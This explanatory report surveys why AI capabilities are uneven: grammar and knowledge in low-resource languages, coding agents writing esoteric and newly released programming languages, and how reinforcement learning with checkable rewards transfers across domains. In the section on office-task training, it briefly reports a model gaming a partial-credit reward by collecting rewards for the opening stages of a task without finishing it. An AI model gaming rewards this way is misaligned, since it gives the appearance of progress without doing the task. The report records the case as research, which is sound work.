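The gap between the top and bottom tiers is 30 to 35 points in most models. Post-training, which uses mostly high-resource languages, lowered the average in every tier. The bottom tier lost the fewest points, but it started with the lowest accuracy. It lost about 18% of its accuracy above chance, compared with about 7% in the top tier.

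Chen and Jumelet also compared sentence pairs that the base model had got right by the same margin. The odds that the post-trained model got them wrong were 2.3 to 4.3 times higher in the bottom tier than in the top one. The model's grasp of grammar therefore does seem more fragile in low-resource languages.

It is less clear how much grammar the models actually lost. Chen and Jumelet scored base models on plain text but post-trained models inside a chat format, which may itself change the probabilities. Gemma 4's score fell from 85.6% to 76.1% by this measure, but only from 84.4% to 82.3% when they asked it which sentence was correct.

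A short introductory sentence naming the language, written in that language, raised the average score after post-training by 2.3 points, with the largest gains in low-resource languages. The same sentence in English raised it by 1.8 points, so much of the benefit may come from telling the model which language to expect.

Agreement is only a small part of grammar. M-GATE also includes sentences that linguists wrote to fool models, such as a Finnish one that uses *Thaimaaseen* for "to Thailand" instead of the correct *Thaimaahan*. The best model scored 0.36 on these sentences, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Several of the same models scored between 0.68 and 0.94 on more ordinary errors, so the low scores are due to how Burkert and colleagues chose the sentences. They also chose different sentences for each language, so scores on this test can't be compared across languages.

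### Knowledge about languages

A model may be able to explain a lot about a language that it can hardly write, because linguists have described thousands of languages in English. This ability depends on how much text there is about the language, in any language.

*Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (Arčon, Klemen and colleagues, 2026) uses a linguistic atlas to create multiple-choice questions about 192 features of 2,660 languages. One question is whether a language has separate words for "hand" and "arm". GPT-4o, a model from 2024, averaged 36.7%, compared with 23.4% for random guessing and 53.9% for always choosing the most common answer for each feature.

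The team grouped the features into topics, such as word order and phonology, and counted Google results for each feature's name. GPT-4o did better on topics with more results, with a correlation of 0.715, compared with 0.571 for Gemma 3 and 0.045 for Llama 3.3. These correlations are across topics, so they do not show whether the models do better on languages with more web pages. With only nine topics, the standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.94 for GPT-4o. Search results are only a proxy for training data, and the topics differ in other ways, such as the number of possible answers. The GPT-4o result is therefore weak evidence that the model knows more about widely discussed topics, and it does not show that more pages on phonology would improve its answers on phonology.

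The evidence across languages is stronger. In a sample of 100 well-documented languages, the three models' accuracy rose with the amount of digital text and data available in each language (rank correlations of 0.60 to 0.73). In the full set, the correlations were only about 0.2, but many of those languages have only a few questions each, so their scores are very noisy.

### What cheaper models lose

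*The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues, 2026) tests what a teacher of early reading needs to know about Kiswahili and English, using questions based on Kenyan and British teaching materials. One asks how many consonant sounds the letters "dh" stand for in *fedha*. The best models scored above 90% in both languages, but schools in poorer countries may need a model small enough to run on a phone or tablet. Qwen3.5 9B, the best model with fewer than 10 billion parameters, scored 91.7% on English and 51.9% on Kiswahili. The second-best model of that size scored 73.0% on English and 40.7% on Kiswahili.

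The average gap was 12 points among models that run in the cloud and 23 among those that fit on a phone or tablet. The two sets of questions were not designed to be equally difficult, so the difference between the two gaps is more informative than the size of either. All the questions are in English, even those about Kiswahili. Lelièvre and colleagues therefore treat the scores as an upper bound, and a model that passes might still write poor Kiswahili.

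Compressing a larger model can also worsen its performance in its weaker languages. Rasymas and Kvedaras worked with *mixture-of-experts* models, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. To save memory, they deleted the experts that contributed least when the model processed a sample of text. Engineers usually use English text for this sample.

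Deleting a quarter of the experts based on an English sample lowered reading-comprehension scores by a median of 1.7 points in English and 21.4 points in Lithuanian. In the worst case, a Qwen model's Lithuanian score fell from 89.9% to 22.3%, no better than guessing among four answers. Its English score dropped by only one point, so an English test would have missed almost all of the damage.

Using Lithuanian text to choose the experts prevented most of the damage and did not significantly harm English comprehension in any of the 16 comparisons. A likely reason is that the two languages share most experts in the middle layers but differ near the output. In the last layers, 55–72% of Lithuanian traffic goes to eight experts, compared with 19–39% for English, and some of those eight look unimportant in an English sample. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, and the study covers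 only one low-resource language. Scarce pretraining data cannot explain the sudden loss, because these models had already learned good Lithuanian.

### How fast the gap is closing

M-GATE covers models released between May 2024 and June 2026. Over that period, the average translation score rose from 0.33 to 0.51 in low-resource languages and from 0.82 to 0.85 in high-resource ones, so the average gap shrank from 0.49 to 0.34. The best recent models reach about 0.74 in low-resource languages.

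Part of this is a ceiling effect, since a score of 0.82 can rise by at most 0.18. A fairer comparison is the percentage by which the shortfall from a perfect score shrank, which was 27% in low-resource languages and 17% in high-resource ones. Low-resource languages still improved faster by this measure, but not by the factor of six that the raw gains suggest. If the highest realistic score were 0.92, because even good translations lose something, both shortfalls would have fallen by about 30%. The gap in scores has clearly narrowed, but it is uncertain whether low-resource languages are improving faster relative to the room they had to improve.

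The trend is also based on different models, few of them from before 2025, so its starting point is uncertain. Comparing successive models from one developer is a useful check. In the chain test by Skorobogat and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B passed 72.7% of texts on the high-resource chains and 1% on the low-resource ones. The slightly larger Gemma 4 31B passed 89% and 32%. Nearly all of the low-resource gain came from the African chain, where the pass rate rose from 2% to 60%. On the chain through Quechua and Guarani, it rose from zero to 4%.

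## Programming languages that models have rarely seen

Some programming languages are as scarce in training data as Guarani or Fijian, but code is much easier to check than a translation. Judging a translation takes a speaker of the language or another model, whereas a computer can run a program and show within seconds whether it works. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested leading models on simple programming problems in languages that hardly anyone uses, and the models failed almost completely. A few months later, a follow-up study let models run and revise their code freely, and one model that had failed earlier solved nearly every problem.

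### Easy in Python, almost impossible in Brainfuck

EsoLang-Bench, first published in March 2026 and revised in May, has 80 problems in four tiers of difficulty, from printing "Hello World" to finding the longest increasing subsequence in a list. A program must pass six tests to count as a solution. Models attempt the same problems in five esoteric languages, which people invented as jokes or puzzles: Brainfuck, Befunge-98, Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare. Befunge-98 programs are grids that the computer can read in any of four directions. Whitespace programs consist only of spaces, tabs and line breaks. Unlambda has no variables, only functions applied to functions, and Shakespeare programs read like the script of a play.

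Sharma and Chopra estimated how rare these languages are by counting repositories on GitHub, where programmers share code. They found 684,596 repositories tagged as Python, 2,028 as the esoteric language Brainfuck and 11 as Shakespeare, another esoteric language. Python therefore had about 340 times as many as Brainfuck and over 60,000 times as many as Shakespeare. These counts are only a proxy for the amount of each language in training data.

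GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 problems in both Python and JavaScript, and Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-235B solved 79 in each. In the esoteric languages, no model scored above 6.2% on its first attempt, although every prompt included full documentation of the language. Sharma and Chopra report that adding three solved examples raised scores by 0.8 percentage points on average, but the scores in their table give an average gain of only about 0.25 points. They also tried running each program, showing the model the results, and letting it revise up to five times. This produced the highest score in the study, 11.2%, when GPT-5.4 solved nine problems in Befunge-98, all from the easiest tier.

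Every model scored zero in Whitespace. The models kept adding visible characters, such as an English introduction, and the interpreter (the program that runs the code) rejected them. Whitespace is supposed to ignore visible characters, so the interpreter seems to have been too strict. A more lenient interpreter might not have helped much, because the spaces between the English words would still have counted as instructions.

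### The same problems with a workspace

*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, June 2026) tested six *agents* on four of the five languages, leaving out Unlambda because its interpreter was slow. An agent is a model that works in steps with tools, here a file editor and a command line.

In the original benchmark, a model had to return each program in a single response, could revise it at most five times, and started every problem from scratch. An agent worked through all 80 problems in one session and kept its files, so it could reuse code from earlier problems. It could also run programs as often as it liked on inputs it chose before submitting a solution for testing, which it could do up to three times per problem.

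In one respect, the agents had less help. Feedback in the original benchmark included the tests' inputs and correct outputs, but the agents learned only how many of the six tests they had passed, so they had to work out for themselves which cases might fail.

The table shows the percentage of problems each agent solved.

| Agent | Brainfuck | Befunge-98 | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
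| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning setting | 98.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 100 | 87.5 | 86.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.0 | 80.0 | 100 | 70.0 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.3 | 13.8 | 88.8 | 21.3 | 32.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 24.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 11.3 |

GPT-5.4 had used the same reasoning setting in the original benchmark, where it solved no problems in Whitespace. Sharma and colleagues ran each session three times, and the number of solved problems never varied by more than two.

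A test in a familiar language would not have revealed these differences. On SWE-Bench Verified, which tests agents on fixing real problems in Python projects, the six agents' scores were within 6.6 points of each other, and Kimi K2.5 was less than three points behind Opus 4.6. However, Kimi K2.5's low average in the table may belong to an earlier release, because the study's settings list the model as "kimi-k2-thinking", the name of that release.

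The two studies also differed in smaller ways. The agents' reference sheet for Brainfuck gave more specific advice than the original documentation, such as how to print a number in decimal. The agents' interpreters let a program run for ten million steps, whereas the original Befunge-98 interpreter stopped after 200,000. The improvement from 11% to 100% therefore can't be credited to any single change, but further experiments in the agent study help separate the causes.

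### Writing a program that writes the program

A Brainfuck program works on a long row of cells, each holding a number from 0 to 255. Its commands move one cell left or right, add or subtract one, read or print a character, and repeat a piece of code until a cell reaches zero. The fourth problem in the benchmark is to add two integers, which takes one short line in Python. In Brainfuck, a number like 999 doesn't fit in a cell, so the program has to store each digit separately, carry from one digit to the next, and handle minus signs. The programmer must remember what is in each cell and which cell the program is on.

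Opus 4.6 wrote the first three programs by hand. Its handwritten version of the fourth was 1,884 bytes long and failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated a 24,500-byte Brainfuck program, which passed all six tests.

The Python program named the cells and tracked the current position. To add the contents of cell 3 to cell 7, for example, such a generator calculates that the cells are four apart and writes `[->>>>+<<<<]`. If the layout changes, it recalculates the distance, whereas someone editing by hand would have to find and correct every affected line. Opus reused the program's functions for the rest of the session and added new ones as needed.

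Sharma and colleagues call this approach *metaprogramming*. Nothing in the prompt suggested it, but GPT-5.4 also came up with it and wrote a generator with much the same structure. In Whitespace, Opus wrote a generator before attempting the first problem, so it could work with named instructions instead of invisible characters. In Shakespeare, where programs consist of stylised English sentences, the strongest agents mostly wrote the code directly.

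### Which parts of the setup mattered

Sharma and colleagues banned the generators to test whether they were responsible for the high scores. In Brainfuck, Opus 4.6 fell from 64 solved problems to 27, and GPT-5.4 fell from 79 to 29. Scores in Befunge-98 also dropped sharply. Opus solved 63 Brainfuck problems with generators written in JavaScript and 55 with generators in Rust, so the generators did not have to be in Python.

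The ban may exaggerate the effect somewhat, because the researchers enforced it by removing the agents' command line, which also stopped the agents from writing scripts to test a program on many inputs. Even so, GPT-5.4 wrote 29 solutions by hand, far more than the five it managed in the original benchmark with five rounds of feedback. The workspace seems to have helped considerably even without generators, though some of the gain may come from the more specific reference sheet.

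Sharma and colleagues also tested whether telling weaker agents about the strategy was enough. They gave the agents detailed written advice based on Opus's successful session, including how to build a generator, how to store digits and what to test. In a separate condition, they added a small library of working Python code for generating Brainfuck, but no solutions to the problems. The table shows how many of the 80 Brainfuck problems each agent solved.

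| Agent | No help | Written advice | Advice and library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini could evidently use a generator but could not build a reliable one, even with instructions. Haiku could not use one that already worked. The library came from sessions on the same 80 problems, so it suited them unusually well, and a general-purpose library might help less.

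The Befunge-98 results are harder to explain. GPT-5.4 mini solved 11 problems without extra code and 64 with it, even though the code was only a simulator for running Befunge-98 programs, which the agent could already do with the interpreter.

Allowing more test runs helped only some agents. When Sharma and colleagues raised the limit from three runs per problem to unlimited, Opus improved in both Brainfuck and Befunge-98, Sonnet improved only in Befunge-98, and Haiku stayed near zero in both. Opus also solved the first 20 Befunge-98 problems with about half as many tokens as Sonnet used, because once it had a good set of functions, each new problem took less work.

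### New languages for ordinary work

Many companies have in-house programming languages that never appear in public training data. In *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026) used two new public languages, Gleam and MoonBit, as stand-ins for these. Both are designed for everyday programming and resemble established languages. In July 2025, GitHub had about 2,900 repositories in Gleam and 400 in MoonBit, compared with 22,200 in Racket, a fairly obscure older language, and 21.5 million in Python.

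Researchers assembled three sets of problems, each available in the same nine languages, and tested GPT-4o, o3-mini and two Qwen models on them. On the hardest set, of 227 problems, the models solved 59–89% in Python and Java, 27–84% in five less common languages, and 0–1% in Gleam and MoonBit. The training data for GPT-4o and o3-mini end in October 2023, before Gleam or MoonBit had a stable release, so current models may well do better in both.

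Scores depended on more than the number of repositories. Models usually did better in Lua than in R, though R has nearly twice as many repositories. Giagnorio and colleagues suggest that this is because Lua is more like Python. Most failed programs in the older languages were grammatically valid but did the wrong thing, while most in Gleam and MoonBit broke the rules of the language. Such errors made up about two-thirds of GPT-4o's failures in those two languages and up to 90% of o3-mini's failures in Gleam.

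Giagnorio and colleagues then tried several ways of teaching models the new languages. The table shows the percentage of the hardest problems that versions of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Coder solved with each method.

| Method | Gleam | MoonBit |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 0 | 1 |
| Five similar examples in the prompt | 1 | 6 |
| Retrieved documentation in the prompt | 1 | 7 |
| Fine-tuning | 3 | 11 |
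| Further pretraining | 12 | 26 |
| Further pretraining and weight transfer | 26 | 33 |

Further pretraining continues a model's original training, using code and documentation in the new language. It probably worked better than fine-tuning because it could use whole files, whereas fine-tuning needed functions with written descriptions. For Gleam, this meant 28.3 million tokens for further pretraining but only 3.6 million for fine-tuning. Even the larger figure is only about one part in 200,000 of the Olmo 3 pretraining mix.

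This extra training has a drawback. It can damage a chat model's ability to follow instructions, so the team applied it to the base model, which had never learned to follow them. Weight transfer then adds that ability without another round of training:

new model = base model trained on Gleam + (chat model − original base model)

The subtraction is done separately for each parameter, and the result captures what post-training changed. Adding this difference to the retrained model takes almost no compute. The method works only if all three models have the same architecture and size and the developer has released both a base and a chat version. With it, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 22% of the hardest Gleam problems, compared with 4% for a fine-tuned Qwen model four times its size.

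Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Coding Assistants Support Emerging Programming Languages?*, let models run their code and revise it, which Giagnorio and colleagues did not. The study used Cangjie, a language released in 2024 for writing apps for the HarmonyOS operating system. GPT-5 solved 4.8% of 248 tasks without help and 50.4% when the prompt included a short, 2,146-token summary of Cangjie's syntax. With retrieval, it solved 33.9% when given examples of Cangjie code and 26.2% when given documentation. It solved 66.9% as an agent that could read the documentation and run the compiler, which checks and translates the code before it runs.

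When the models had no help, about 83% of their failures came from using another language's syntax, such as writing `if x > 0:` as in Python, when Cangjie requires parentheses around the condition. Knowledge of familiar languages can therefore interfere with writing an unfamiliar one. When Cheng and colleagues gave GPT-5 a correct Python solution to translate, along with the syntax summary, its score fell from 50.4% to 37.9%, because it copied more Python conventions. The same Python solutions raised the agent's score to 77.0%, presumably because it could correct the Python-style code when the compiler rejected it.

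As with Brainfuck, tools helped only models that could use them well. Qwen3-Coder solved 34% of the tasks with the syntax summary but only 19–21% as an agent, depending on the software that ran it. On tasks that involve writing a single function, GPT-5 wrote ten separate drafts with the syntax summary, and at least one draft passed the final tests in 96.3% of cases. As an agent, it solved 84.8% of these tasks and used about eight times as many tokens. This comparison favours the drafts, since only one of the ten had to pass, while the agent had to submit a single program without seeing the final tests. If a developer already has good tests, though, drafting several programs and keeping one that passes may be the better choice.

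### Hard, or merely rare?

Esoteric languages are difficult by design, so models might do badly in them however much training data they had. Sharma and Chopra reply that models can solve olympiad mathematics, so difficulty alone shouldn't reduce them to single-digit scores. This argument is weak because a model can be good at proofs and still be unable to keep track of thousands of Brainfuck commands. The perfect scores in Python show that the problems are easy, but the solutions may still be hard to write in Brainfuck. There is also no human baseline.

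Scores within the group don't follow rarity either. Befunge-98 has fewer tagged repositories than Whitespace or Brainfuck, yet models scored highest on it in the original benchmark. The Sonnet 4.6 agent solved 70% of the problems in Shakespeare and 15% in Brainfuck, which has over 180 times as many repositories. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that proving their explanation would require training models on different amounts of an invented language.

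Brainfuck's rules fit on a page, and only 15–20% of GPT-5.4's failed first attempts broke them. More often, its programs ran but gave the wrong answer. This suggests that much of the difficulty lies in the language itself, and it explains why generators, which take over the bookkeeping, helped so much.

Gleam, MoonBit and Cangjie are much better evidence than Brainfuck that rarity matters. They are designed to be convenient, yet models that handled similar languages well failed almost completely, mostly because they didn't know the syntax. The further pretraining on Gleam and MoonBit is close to the experiment Sharma and Chopra ask for, because it changed only how much of the languages the model had seen. So a lack of data is enough to make a capable model fail in an ordinary language, but it is unclear how much of the failure in Brainfuck is due to a lack of data.

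### What a checkable output changes

An agent can obtain some missing knowledge by experiment when the output can be checked and the agent is capable enough to design the experiment and use the result. For example, if it can't reliably predict how Befunge-98 handles a command, it can write a three-character program and run it. Experiments don't help with a fact like someone's birthday, which a model has to look up because trying dates wouldn't reveal which one is right.

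Checking also makes the model's confidence less important. Bhatia's puzzle network had high confidence even in its illegal moves, but a rule-checking program could have rejected them immediately. A compiler likewise rejects Python syntax in a Cangjie program, however confident the model was when it wrote it.

A compiler can show that a program is valid, but not that it does what the user wanted. When GPT-5 worked as an agent on Cangjie tasks that required a whole class (a group of related functions that share data), 67.9% of its programs compiled, but only 32.1% passed the tests.

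## Reinforcement learning concentrated on mathematics and code

A program that can check answers is useful during training too, because it lets a model practise without anyone marking its work. Karpathy (2025) writes in *2025 LLM Year in Review* that laboratories began the year with three standard training stages: pretraining, fine-tuning on example answers, and *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. In the third stage, a second network called a *reward model* learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the language model is trained to score highly with it. During 2025, laboratories added a fourth major stage, *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which a checking program replaces the reward model.

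### How the training works

In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters this way, separately in each of four domains: mathematics, programming, general knowledge, and writing database queries in SQL. At each training step, the model received 64 problems and wrote eight attempts at each, which differed because it chose its words with some randomness.

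A program then scored every attempt. For mathematics, it compared the final answer with the known one, accepting equivalent expressions. For programming, it ran the code against a set of tests. For SQL, it ran the query and checked whether the result matched that of a correct query. A right attempt earned one point and a wrong one earned nothing, except that a malformed SQL answer lost a point.

The training algorithm compares the attempts at each problem with one another. If two of the eight are right, the average reward is 0.25, so each right attempt is 0.75 above average and each wrong one is 0.25 below it. In the simplest version, the algorithm adjusts the parameters in proportion to these differences, making the tokens of the right attempts more likely and those of the wrong attempts less likely. Over 200 steps, the model makes 102,400 attempts.

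The checking program scores only the answer, not the reasoning. Reasoning that tends to lead to right answers becomes more common, so nobody has to write example solutions. But if all eight attempts fail, their scores all equal the average and the model learns nothing from them. This happened to Noukhovitch's Olmo model on the hardest contest questions. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, eight attempts will include a right answer only about 8% of the time. If it solves the problem 0.1% of the time, they will include one only about 0.8% of the time.

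### Why it gathers in a few domains

In a November 2025 post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), Karpathy lists three conditions for this kind of practice. The model must be able to start over and to make many attempts efficiently, and an automatic process must be able to reward each attempt. A mathematics exercise meets all three conditions, unlike advising a client through a divorce, which meets none.

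Where a task meets the conditions, practice material is plentiful. Zhu and colleagues assembled 456,285 mathematics questions, 504,885 programming tasks and 2.5 million synthetic SQL tasks from existing collections. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 100 programs that generate puzzles along with a way to check the answers. These programs can produce as many new problems as a laboratory wants, at any chosen difficulty. Laboratories can therefore create more training material for mathematics and code, whereas coverage of rare facts and low-resource languages depends on what people happened to write down.

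Office work is much harder to turn into exercises. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues at Surge AI, a company that supplies training data, built 430 tasks involving spreadsheets, calendars, files and web browsers (*Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, 2026). They had to discard 27 tasks that relied on restricted outside services or did not run the same way every time. A successful attempt typically took 30 to 40 rounds of tool use and 80,000 to 100,000 tokens. In four attempts at each task, the untrained model fully solved only 16.8% of the tasks at least once.

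Because the model had so few successes to learn from, Mehta and colleagues first fine-tuned it on a stronger model's solutions and then gave it partial credit during reinforcement learning. An earlier scheme had rewarded the opening stages of an attempt separately, but the model learned to collect those rewards without finishing the task.

In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng describes improving models as a piecemeal process. A laboratory that wants a model to be good at a niche in finance gathers or generates data for that niche. Engineers build many simulated websites where a model can practise using a web browser. The domains that improve therefore depend partly on which ones laboratories choose to work on.

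### Karpathy's four factors

Karpathy made the same point about laboratories' choices in an onstage conversation in April 2026 (Sequoia Capital, *Andrej Karpathy*, 2026). He attributed current models' uneven abilities to "some kind of combination" of whether a task is verifiable and whether "labs care" about it. Laboratories build more training environments for valuable work such as programming, and he suspects that they have left out many checkable tasks because few customers need them.

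Karpathy's example was chess. Models improved a lot at it between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and many people took this for general progress. He said they improved because "a huge amount of chess data made it into the pre-training set" after someone at OpenAI decided to add it.

A longer version of the theory stands in Karpathy's *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (2026):

capability spike ≈ verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value

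A language model wrote this summary from the transcript and Karpathy's earlier posts, and Karpathy read it before publishing it. The formula does not appear in the transcript and is best read as a checklist. Nobody has measured the four factors, and they overlap, since economic value presumably matters mostly because it attracts laboratories' attention. Multiplying them also implies that a task with almost no economic value should show almost no spike, but chess seems to be a counterexample.

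The chess example is an anecdote Karpathy remembered reading online. GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, so the example can't show how much of the improvement came from the added games. If he is right, though, the improvement came from chess coverage in the pretraining data, without reinforcement learning, and didn't depend on a program being able to check chess moves.

Verifiability better explains why Karpathy finds that his agents write code that works but is often bloated, repetitive and brittle. When he repeatedly asked a model to simplify a small program as far as possible, it could not. He guesses that the training included no reward for elegance, or not a good enough one. Tests can show that code runs correctly, but they don't measure whether another programmer would want to maintain it.

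### Whether the gains stay local

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested whether practice improves only the skill practised, in which case a model's strengths and weaknesses would mirror its training exercises. They used Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model that had only been pretrained. Earlier comparisons had changed the training questions and the type of reward together, but Yin and colleagues varied them separately, with the same algorithm and about 5,000 questions in every run.

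The questions came from mathematics contests, a mixed collection of mostly scientific web questions, or ordinary chat requests. The reward came from either a verifier, which compared the final answer with a reference answer, or a reward model, which rated the whole response without using the reference answer. The table shows results, as percentages, on MATH500 (mathematics), HumanEval (short programming problems) and AlpacaEval (chat requests, where another model judges which answer is better).

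| Training questions | Reward | Mathematics | Code | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Web questions | Verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Every kind of training improved mathematics and code by similar amounts. Training on chat requests, which have no right answers to check, raised MATH500 scores as much as training on mathematics did. Mathematics training with a verifier kept a small lead only on the harder AIME contests, at 14.3% against 11.7%. Conversation, however, improved most when the questions were open-ended and a reward model scored the responses, and it was much weaker after training with a verifier. A larger model, with 8 billion parameters, showed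 the same pattern.

The gains in mathematics seem to be real. Yin and colleagues sorted the errors on MATH500 and found that reasoning mistakes fell from 26.6% of answers to about 20%, while badly formatted answers were rare from the start. The gains in code are harder to interpret. Before training, the larger model scored 32.9% on HumanEval and the smaller one scored 58.5%. The larger model is unlikely to have been that much worse at programming, so some of its later improvement probably came from learning to answer in the expected way.

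The conversation scores also call for some caution because the reward model and the AlpacaEval judge both estimate which answer a person would like, so training with the reward model is good preparation for the judge's test. Absolute scores also depend heavily on the judge. The model trained on chat scored 61.2% with one judge and 21.9% with another. However, both judges ranked it well above the models trained with a verifier, and its lead on a second conversation test remained after correcting for length and formatting.

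None of the training reliably improved scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The untrained model scored 43.4%, and the trained versions scored between 38.9% and 49.0% with no clear pattern. This result would be expected if the training improves how a model uses its knowledge without adding much to it.

### Transfer between checkable domains

Stojanovski and colleagues looked at a narrower kind of transfer, from one family of generated puzzles to another. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which has 3 billion parameters, on a single family and then tested it on families it had not practised. These are some of the results, in percent:

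| Trained on | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Algebra | 23.8 | 52.9 |
| Algorithms | Geometry | 0.8 | 23.2 |
| Games | Algebra | 23.8 | 45.6 |
| Logic | Graphs | 19.8 | 28.9 |
| Logic | Games | 8.4 | 7.6 |
| Algebra | ARC grid puzzles | 6.5 | 4.2 |

Practice with algorithms more than doubled the algebra score, a surprisingly large effect. Some of the gain may again come from learning how to present an answer, since rewards rose steeply at the start of training as the model picked up the required format. The effect also depends on the model. When the team trained two small models on generated mathematics problems, the Qwen model gained 9.7 points on the established MATH test, while a Llama model of similar size gained 1.1 points despite training for longer. On easier school mathematics, each gained half a point, which is well within the margin of error.

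Zhu and colleagues found a more lopsided pattern among their four domains. They reported their results as bounds, meaning accuracies that a model should at least reach, with high probability, on new questions from a given source. The bound for the domain in which a model trained is

accuracy ≥ measured accuracy − (1 + 1/√*n*) × √[(*C* ln 2 + 2 ln *C* + ln(2/*δ*)) / 2*m*]

Here *m* is the number of training questions, *n* is the number of answers sampled per question, and *δ* is the chance that the bound is wrong. *C* is the number of bits needed to describe everything that training changed in the model. A smaller *C* leaves less room for memorising the training questions, so the bound is tighter.

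To keep *C* small, the team transferred what each trained model had learned to a copy in which only 3,984 numbers could change and rounded those numbers. In mathematics, the change took 7,726 bits, less than a kilobyte. With *n* = 64 and *δ* = 0.05, the formula subtracts about 8.6 percentage points. Measuring accuracy on a sample of the questions, as the team did, takes off about two more points.

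The compressed models kept 84–97% of the accuracy of the fully trained ones. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, one imaginary biography took 47.6 bits, so a change of 7,726 bits could hold about 160 of them. A change that small cannot contain a new body of knowledge, so reinforcement learning must work mostly by making better use of what the model had already learned in pretraining.

Bounds for other domains are simpler because the model never saw those questions in training. *C* drops out, and the allowance shrinks to about 2.4 points. In nine of the twelve pairings, training in one domain raised the bound in another above the untrained model's accuracy. Training on mathematics helped in all three other domains, including by 25.9 points in general knowledge. Training on SQL also improved general knowledge, but its bound in mathematics was four points below the untrained model's accuracy.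 Models trained in the other domains had bounds below 13% on SQL problems, compared with about 56% for the model trained on SQL.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that mathematical training produces broadly useful representations. The answer formats could explain part of the pattern more simply. In both mathematics and general knowledge, the model has to put its final answer in a box, or the checker counts it as wrong. A model trained on mathematics has therefore already practised the format of the general-knowledge test. SQL problems use a different format, in which the model can send trial queries to a database for up to five rounds before marking its final answer. SQL is so common that ignorance of it seems unlikely to explain why the untrained model's accuracy on these problems was only about 5%.

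### What small models can tell us

The models in these three studies have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and many deployed models are tens or hundreds of times larger. The amount of training differs too. Each of Yin and colleagues' runs on the smaller model took about three hours on eight graphics processors and excluded the long step-by-step reasoning that frontier models rely on.

A short training run teaches a base model general skills, such as reading the question properly, working through it and putting the answer in the right place. A model can learn these skills from any domain, which may be why the choice of training questions mattered so little for mathematics and code. In one comparison, training on 1,000 chat requests produced most of the gain on MATH500. A frontier model already has these skills, so further training has to teach it something more specialised, which may not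 carry over to other domains as well. Olmo 3's longest reinforcement-learning run raised mathematics scores while factual scores fell, which is weak evidence for this.

So the small studies are good evidence that gains can cross domains, but the size of those gains is a poor guide to what a frontier laboratory should expect. Mehta and colleagues worked closer to frontier scale, using Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a model with 122 billion parameters, about 10 billion of which are active for any one token. After training on 363 office tasks, none of them in software engineering, the model improved from 20.5% to 26.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of repairing real software, and from 44.9% to 47.7% on Terminal-Bench 2, which tests work at a command line.

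The trained model also ran a formal test in 73% of its attempts at SWE-Bench Pro, up from 38%, and added far fewer lines of code. Checking one's work would help in almost any job, so this kind of transfer is plausible. But there was only one training run, and the design can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of copying a stronger model's solutions.

### Competing readings of the gap

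AI models are strongest in mathematics. In 2026, AI systems helped produce computer-checked proofs of the Riemann hypothesis (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026) and of the breakdown of smooth fluid flow under the Navier–Stokes equations (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, September 2026). Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, November 2026). Much everyday experience fits this, as do Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work. The gap is hard to measure, though, because open-ended answers can't be marked as valid or invalid the way proofs can. Yin and colleagues found that the score for an open-ended answer can fall by two-thirds when a different judge marks it. It is therefore easier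 to show that models are improving quickly in mathematics than that they are improving slowly at everything else.

In *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) attributes the gap to the difference between training environments and real work. A robot can learn to walk in a simulation because, as one robotics executive put it, "the floor doesn't do anything". Hammering a nail is harder to learn this way, because a small error in the simulated forces between hand and hammer can teach the robot a technique that fails in reality. Lee argues that programming resembles walking. Python follows exact rules, so whatever works in training also works outside it. The same is true of mathematics written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Most office jobs involve other people, whose reactions nobody can simulate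 well. Lee therefore doubts the common prediction that AI will severely disrupt other professions in 2027 or 2028.

Reinforcement learning needs tasks that are repeatable as well as verifiable. The price agreed in a negotiation is easy to check and can serve as a reward, but a laboratory has no way to replay the same negotiation thousands of times with a realistic opponent. Lee's account is less convincing as an explanation of AI's modest economic impact, because companies can be slow to adopt a tool that already works.

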